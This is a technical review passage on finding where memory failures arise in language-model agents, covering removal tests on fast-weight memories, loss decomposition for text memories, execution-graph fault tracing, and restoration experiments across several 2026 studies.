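In *Memory as a Cache* (Wang and Liu, 2026), the storage location is known in advance. The model encodes each block of 64 tokens separately, so a hidden fact can't leak into the entries of other blocks. Deleting the block with the fact reduced retrieval from between 0.03 and 0.82 to 0.003 or less in all 40 test settings. Deleting a neighbouring block changed retrieval by less than 0.04.

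A second experiment by Wang and Liu shows why some accuracy can remain after a removal. In small models trained to copy rare words, deleting every block that contained the evidence lowered accuracy from about 0.60 to 0.36. The remaining accuracy came from the memory of the current block, the tokens in it, and the model's weights. Someone who saw only the 0.36 might have wrongly concluded that the deleted memory had spare copies.

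Distributing an item widely doesn't protect it from precise removal. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes a model that adds five facts into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. Subtracting the writes of one fact reduced its recall from 82.5 to 4.3 percent, about chance, and left the other four at 84.1 percent. When the model answered from memory alone, it recalled the deleted fact only 3.5 percent of the time. This check matters because the low score in the first test could also mean that the fact was still in memory but other parts of the model overrode it.

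A removal that has no effect needs just as much care, because the model may hardly use what was removed. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studies models that reason about images using internal slots. Replacing the slots' contents with zeros, noise or a fixed vector changed accuracy by at most 0.027, while changing the markers around the slots had a strong effect. Accuracy held up because the models hardly used the contents, not because the contents were well backed up. Similarly, the model that Larson studied lost almost nothing without its second matrix.

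### A removal test for the fast-weight memory

To test the consensus claim, researchers could remove equal numbers of hits, misses and randomly chosen slots, and compare how much each removal changes the answer. The needles should be in the first half of the text, which attention cannot access directly.

The hits and misses being removed also have to match in layer and weight. In the 8320 trace, removing seven hits at the first digit would eliminate almost all of layer 2's read, while removing seven misses would mostly affect layer 10. The comparison is fairer within layer 10 at the other five digits, where it has at least three hits and three misses at each. Layer 2 never has more than one miss, so testing it properly requires many more questions.

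An experimenter should keep the selected addresses and weights fixed during the removal. Otherwise the ninth-best slot would replace the missing one. Restoring a slot's value from before the model read the text is better than setting it to zero, which would also delete older material. Random slots should come from those the model read, because changing an unread slot can't affect a top-k read. A few unread slots are still useful for checking that the software works.

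| How the memory works | Removing hits | Removing misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each hit holds a copy | Little effect until few are left | Little effect, or a clearer answer |
| One hit does most of the work | Large effect only if that slot is removed | Little effect |
| Slots hold parts that work together | Each removal hurts | May hurt, if misses help cancel old material |
| The model gets the answer elsewhere | No effect, even if all are removed | No effect |

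The experimenter has to remove slots in larger groups, up to all the hits, because removing them one at a time would make the first and last rows look the same. The probability of the correct digit is a better measure than the answer, which may stay the same until the evidence is nearly gone. Changes in layer 2 also alter the query in layer 10, so the experimenter should run each test twice, once letting layer 10 select new slots and once keeping its original slots fixed.

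Wrong answers would test the voting idea most directly. Suppose five slots hold the needed digit, but a larger group of misses favours another digit. If removing those misses restores the right answer and removing equally weighted random slots doesn't, the memory still held the digit, but the wrong slots outweighed it.

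## Finding the faulty stage in text-based memory systems

Text memories are easier to diagnose than neural ones because people can read the entries. In many of these systems, though, a language model writes the entries, and it can leave out or change a detail needed to answer a later question.

### Readable entries can still be wrong

Some systems keep conversations word for word and search them for relevant passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Others use a language model to extract separate facts, as the open-source system Mem0 does, or to keep running notes. A few store facts in a fixed structure of subject, relation and value, such as "Leeds train, platform, 7".

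Distorted entries are hard to notice because they still read well. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples from Mem0, collected with an automatic diagnosis tool. One entry recorded that a user had bought a new tennis racket at a sports store downtown. An update turned it into a note about improving the user's tennis with a new racket, so Mem0 could no longer answer where the racket came from. When a user named Dave mentioned a second visit to a car show, an update changed the date of the first visit instead of adding another entry. In a third conversation, the assistant recommended music venues in Portland, but Mem0 stored none of them because it was instructed to keep only facts from the user's messages.

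Dave's altered entry looks like a good record, so a reader can see that something is missing only by comparing it with the original conversation or earlier versions of the entry.

An agent can also cite a wrong entry as evidence for a wrong answer. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that remembers pictures and had labelled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When someone asked which photos showed frangipani, the agent retrieved that entry, cited it and returned the wrong photo. Checking the answer against the cited entry would not have revealed the mistake, because the entry contained the same wrong label.

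### Three losses that add up

Goyal and Ray measured where text memories lose information by giving the model better and better evidence. For *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, they wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers are random codes, so a model can't know them from training and a program can score them exactly. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the notes and answered the questions under three conditions:

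- **Normal reading.** The system consults its memory as usual. Call the accuracy a_normal.
- **Stored evidence.** The experimenters supply the exact stored items that contain the answer. Call the accuracy a_stored.
- **Raw evidence.** The experimenters supply the original event from the history. Call the accuracy a_raw.

The differences between these accuracies define the losses:

retrieval loss = a_stored − a_normal

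construction loss = a_raw − a_stored

reader loss = 1 − a_raw

The three parts add up to 1 − a_normal, the total loss, because a_stored and a_raw cancel. The parts correspond roughly to matching errors, storage failures and use failures.

The table gives the results for two of the formats. The accuracies in the first three rows follow from the published losses.

| | Raw passages with search | Running notes |
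|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, normal reading | 0.550 | 0.416 |
| Accuracy, stored evidence | 0.914 | 0.452 |
| Accuracy, raw evidence | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Retrieval loss | 0.364 (81%) | 0.036 (6%) |
| Construction loss | 0.005 (1%) | 0.467 (80%) |
| Reader loss | 0.081 (18%) | 0.081 (14%) |
| Total loss | 0.450 | 0.584 |

Further experiments in the same study support both verdicts. Qwen's accuracy fell from 47 percent with its own notes to 34 percent with Llama's, while Llama's rose from 38 to 48 percent when it read Qwen's notes. Rewriting the notes in the reader's style did not help, so unfamiliar wording probably wasn't the problem. Goyal and Ray also had the new model repair inherited notes without access to the original history. In 96 attempts, the repaired notes never reached 90 percent of the accuracy of freshly written ones. With the history available, Qwen reached that level in 34 of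 48 cases, while Llama always ran out of output space before reaching it.

In the tests on raw passages, only the embedding model changed. This model turns each passage into the vector that the search compares with the question. Re-embedding every passage with a newer version of the model raised accuracy from 42.6 to 54.5 percent. Re-embedding half of them raised it only to 47.5 percent, because vectors from the two versions aren't properly comparable. The stored text was identical throughout, so these differences must come from matching.

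### What the subtraction assumes

The method assumes that giving the model the right items is equivalent to a perfect search. This assumption failed for the fixed-structure memory, where answering normally involves following links between facts. The models did worse with isolated facts than with their usual access, so the retrieval loss would have been negative, and Goyal and Ray left this format out of the analysis. A milder version of the problem may affect the passages. Supplying only relevant passages also removes the irrelevant ones, so if those had confused the model, the subtraction would count a failure to use information as retrieval loss.

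When construction and retrieval both fail on a question, the error is counted only as a construction error. Suppose the notes omit the Leeds platform and the search would also have missed the relevant note. Supplying that note wouldn't correct the answer, because the platform isn't in it, but supplying the original sentence would. Retrieval loss therefore covers only questions that the stored items can still answer. Normal reading missed about 8 percent of those questions with notes (0.036 / 0.452) and 40 percent with passages (0.364 / 0.914).

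Much of this remaining difference may come from how much text the models received. A model reading notes got about 111 kibibytes of them, under a limit of 128 for the whole store, so it saw nearly all the notes and was unlikely to miss one. A model reading passages got only the best eight, each about 512 characters long, or roughly 4 kibibytes in total. The conditions behind the 6 and 81 percent therefore differed in how much text the model read, as well as in whether it read notes or passages. The search was also basic, with no second ranking step.

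Construction loss may also include cases where the notes kept the evidence, but in a form the models couldn't use. In a preliminary test with somewhat longer notes, Qwen preserved 86 percent of the required evidence and Llama 65 percent. Both are well above the 45 percent accuracy with stored notes in the main test. Some questions need several facts, which could explain part of the gap.

Reader loss is whatever remains, including any loss from questions that are simply hard. Goyal and Ray describe the exercise as diagnostic, not a complete account of causes.

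### Following a fact through the program

The subtraction gives average losses, but a developer investigating one wrong answer needs to know which operation to fix. To identify it, Deng and colleagues record an execution graph. Its nodes are operations, such as extracting a fact or running a search, and their inputs and outputs. Its links show which operation used or produced each piece of data, including every version of an entry that the system later changed.

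Suppose a user mentions that the Leeds train leaves from platform 7. The system extracts this correctly, then merges it with another entry into "often takes the train to Leeds". When later asked for the platform, it retrieves the merged entry and answers "platform 3". An ordinary log would list these operations among thousands of others, but in the graph one can follow the links from the user's message and see that the merge lost the platform number.

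The aim is to find the earliest decisive faulty operation. A faulty operation is decisive if everything upstream of it is correct and correcting its output would make the answer right, assuming every later operation worked perfectly. Deng and colleagues use the corrected run only as a definition and don't carry it out, because replaying a long history takes a lot of computation and a later step might fail anyway. If the search would also have missed the Leeds entry, the merge would still count as the decisive fault, even though repairing it alone would not have produced the right answer.

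The test of automatic diagnosis used 160 failures, 40 from each of four systems. One system keeps the latest 32,000 tokens of conversation, and another is ordinary RAG. The other two are Mem0 and EverMemOS, which extracts memories and has a more elaborate search. Three people labelled each case and discussed it if they had no majority. Before discussion, pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3 and 46 percent of their shared cases, so diagnosis is difficult even for people with the full graph.

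The annotators also set aside 67 cases in which the benchmark's question or answer was faulty, and 3 in which the judging model had rejected an acceptable answer. So 70 of the 230 apparent failures, or 30 percent, weren't failures of the memory system. Anyone diagnosing errors on these benchmarks should check the reference answer first.

Deng and colleagues then asked language models to find the faults. One variant of their method starts at the messages most likely to contain the needed fact and follows the graph from there. The other, MemTrace-OBS, searches a list of operations for keywords. The baseline reads the last 600,000 tokens of the log at once. The table gives the results with GPT-5.4.

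| Method | Correct error type | Correct operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log in one go | 51.88% | 18.75% |
| Following the graph (MemTrace) | 54.38% | 38.13% |
| Searching the operations (MemTrace-OBS) | 53.75% | 46.25% |

The best figures in the two columns come from different variants. The graph is hardly better than the log for naming the type of error, but it helps much more with finding the faulty operation, where early faults may lie outside the part of the log that the baseline reads.

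Accuracy varied widely between systems. Searching the operations found the faulty one in 87.5 percent of the RAG failures, where the fault can only lie in the retrieval or the answer. It did so in 55 percent of failures for Mem0 and 35 percent for EverMemOS, but only 7.5 percent for the system that keeps recent conversation. Following the graph did slightly better on Mem0, at 59 percent, and much worse on EverMemOS, at 7.5 percent.

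These methods are also given the correct answer, which a developer investigating a complaint may not have. The graph variant uses it to search for the messages where the fact first appeared. Its top eight results included 70 percent of those messages when it searched with both the question and the correct answer, and 60 percent when it searched with the question alone.

### Repairing the prompts that get the blame

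A diagnosis can be useful even if it is often wrong. Deng and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-5.4 rewrite Mem0's prompts for extracting facts, updating entries and answering questions. After each round, the diagnosis determined which of the three prompts to revise. Three rounds on three conversations raised the score on seven other conversations from 59.08 to 66.70 percent. Without the diagnosis, the same number of rounds lowered it to 44.73 percent.

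That contrast is partly due to the baseline. The optimiser without attribution was given only the final answering step but had to rewrite all three prompts, including two for operations it wasn't shown. A fairer comparison would give it the whole process, or have it revise one prompt chosen at random. The gain of 7.62 points over the original prompts is better evidence that the diagnoses were useful, though it comes from a small set of conversations and the diagnosis tool also received the relevant source messages.

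### A condition that stayed in the store

Garg and colleagues, whose judging model checks the store before the search results, designed questions with answers that depend on one small condition. In *MemFail*, a fictional character, Amara, sends her childhood teacher a postcard only from her hometown. A question places Amara at a distant coastal resort and asks whether she would write one now. The correct answer is no, but the model answered "maybe".

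The store contained enough information to recover the hometown rule, but the search returned one entry in which Amara writes only during "certain visits to places" and another about her postcard collection. Garg and colleagues classify this as a retrieval failure. A better search could have fixed it, but so could a writer that kept the whole rule in one entry.

Another character, Thorne, builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. When asked about a day when it was 5, the model answered "probably not" and suggested he might tinker a little. The system had kept the clockwork figures and a chart of Thorne's motivation but lost the threshold, so no search could have returned it. The model gave hedged answers about both characters, and only checking the full store reveals that the faults occurred at different stages.

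The boundary with use failures is less reliable. A third character, Marek, gives away a carved coin only to friends of at least seven years. The retrieved entry described him as "usually ready" to give it after seven years. The model answered that a friend of eight years would probably get the coin, which Garg and colleagues called a reasoning failure. But "usually" is a good reason to hedge, and even under the original rule, a friend of eight years might not get a coin. Their judging model agreed with human labels in 358 of 364 classifications, but none of the 364 was a reasoning failure, so this check doesn't test the most doubtful category.

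Garg and colleagues also tested a system that stores conversations verbatim, which rules out errors in writing memories. It did best on questions about conditions like Amara's and worst on questions that needed several facts from separate conversations, since nothing had linked those facts in advance. Mem0 handled short statements well but failed to store many details from long descriptions of people. StructMem, which organises facts as a graph, was good at chains of cause and effect and very poor at collecting several preferences of the same kind. Using a stronger model to write the memories helped the systems little and sometimes made them worse.

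### Putting the missing information back

In *Dude, Where's My State?*, an agent alternates between storing a number and recalling an earlier one, and sees only its last four results. To confirm that a missing fact caused an error, Mehrotra and colleagues restored the exact missing result, which raised agents' accuracy from 11.3 to 100 percent. They had removed the older results themselves, so they already knew the cause, and the test confirms that restoring the missing result identifies it.

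A second task shows why the control needs an irrelevant value. At each step the agent had to find the larger of two earlier results, and it scored 64 percent when some of those results were missing. Restoring them raised the score to 100 percent, but adding irrelevant numbers of the same length instead raised it to 71 percent. Without the control, one would attribute a gain of 36 points to the restored information instead of 29.

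The researchers then used restoration on a less obvious fault. A memory had room for all 16 results that the agent might need while adding up earlier sums, but it discarded whichever result had gone unused the longest. The agent scored 41.0 percent. Restoring the discarded results raised this to 93.4 percent, the same score as with a memory that always kept the right 16. Adding irrelevant numbers instead gave 44.4 percent. This was a storage failure caused by a poor rule for what to discard, not by a lack of room.

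One fault can also cause later errors. In one run of 64 additions, 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing, and 26 more were wrong because the agent correctly added numbers that were already wrong. Counting all 45 as separate memory failures would greatly overstate how often memory failed.

Jiang and colleagues applied the same idea to a full system that remembers text and pictures. They replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer recovered, a step that Deng and colleagues only imagined. They traced 394 of 467 failures to a stage this way. Of those, 34 percent came from retrieval, 18 percent from writing, 10 percent from updating and 38 percent from answering. They could not attribute the other 73 failures, some of which may have had more than one fault.

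They also planted errors in entries and reran the system to see which answers changed. Rerunning alone can change answers, so they compared each planted error with a harmless edit that only reordered the sentences. Restoring the original fact corrected 209 of the 267 answers that became wrong, and 3 stayed wrong. The other 55, about a fifth, had changed by chance or also went wrong after the harmless edit, so the planted errors did not cause them.

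Deleting a bad entry helps much less than correcting it. In *StateWise* (2026), agents' outcome score was 80.7 percent with the correct version of an important record, 45.3 percent with the record removed, and only slightly lower than that with a corrupted version.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes a test that gave agents exactly the memories each task required. The agents answered questions almost perfectly but still made many errors when using software tools or producing documents. For these tasks, an agent's score with the right memories is the highest it could reach through better storage and search alone.

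### Why studies blame different stages

Several studies conclude that the main weakness of text memories is search, while others conclude that it is writing or the use of retrieved entries. They disagree partly because they count failures differently.

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 percent with keyword search to 77.2 percent with the best method, a combined search whose results a language model reranked. They put the effect of writing at only 3 to 8 points, but in their table the best and worst ways of writing differ by 8 points under two search methods and by 13 under keyword search.

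The category of retrieval failure also includes facts that the system never stored in enough detail. With the best search method, 11.4 percent of questions ended in a retrieval failure when the memory held raw text, and 18.2 percent when it held summaries. The search method was the same, so part of the difference probably comes from information that the summaries had lost. The comparison isn't exact, because each summary covered a whole session, while each passage of raw text covered three turns.

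If a system wrote down the Leeds train without its platform and then failed to find that entry, Yuan and colleagues would count this as a retrieval failure. Goyal and Ray would count it as a construction loss, Garg and colleagues as a summary failure, and Deng and colleagues as an extraction error. Comparing their percentages directly would be misleading because they classify the same error differently.

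The strongest evidence that search matters comes from experiments that change the search but not the stored text. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six systems that write their own memories with a plain search over the original conversation. Replacing the search model raised the plain system's accuracy on one benchmark from 63.2 to 78.0 percent with the same stored turns. The best memory-writing system scored 64.0 percent, which was slightly better than the plain system only before the replacement. On a second benchmark, the plain system's lead was smaller, 56.2 to 53.9 percent. Zhou and colleagues also bypassed the search in each system and found that some had lost the needed information while writing memories, while others had kept it but failed to retrieve it.

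Which stage fails also depends on the kind of question. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents rely too readily on what they remember, for instance when a memory conflicts with other evidence. In Mem0, A-MEM and LightMem, 61 to 62 percent of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Such questions are hard even when the right entry has been retrieved, so they produce more use failures than questions that ask for a name or a date. On the questions about conflicting evidence, A-MEM mostly failed after retrieval, but LightMem failed at retrieval in 95.7 percent of cases.

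*EdgeMem* (2026) adds two cases from an audit of 27 failures. A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, had stored every fact a question needed, but its search returned only some of the notes, and the answer missed two of three items. CAM, which builds summaries in layers, dropped the key fact while summarising and then deleted the passage it came from.

| Memory | Where the errors mostly arose | Source |
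|---|---|---|
| Raw passages, basic search | Search | *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* |
| Running notes, mostly in view | Writing | *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Extraction, updating, search and answering | Deng and colleagues |
| EverMemOS | Search and answering, with very few extraction errors | Deng and colleagues |
| Linked notes (A-MEM), conflicting evidence | Use of retrieved notes | *MemSyco-Bench* |
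| Records of text and pictures | Answering and search, then writing and updating | Jiang and colleagues |

In these results, systems that keep the original text fail mostly at search or answering. When a model condenses the text, failures can also come from the writing stage, but how often that stage is the main cause depends on the system doing the writing. EverMemOS, for example, extracts memories but rarely loses the needed fact at that stage.

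A single system's performance can also change with the material. Mem0 scored 99.6 percent on storing and recalling numbers in *Dude, Where's My State?*, where every item has a label and the question names it. It scored only 59 percent, before prompt repair, on the conversations Deng and colleagues used, because it had to select what to store before receiving the questions.
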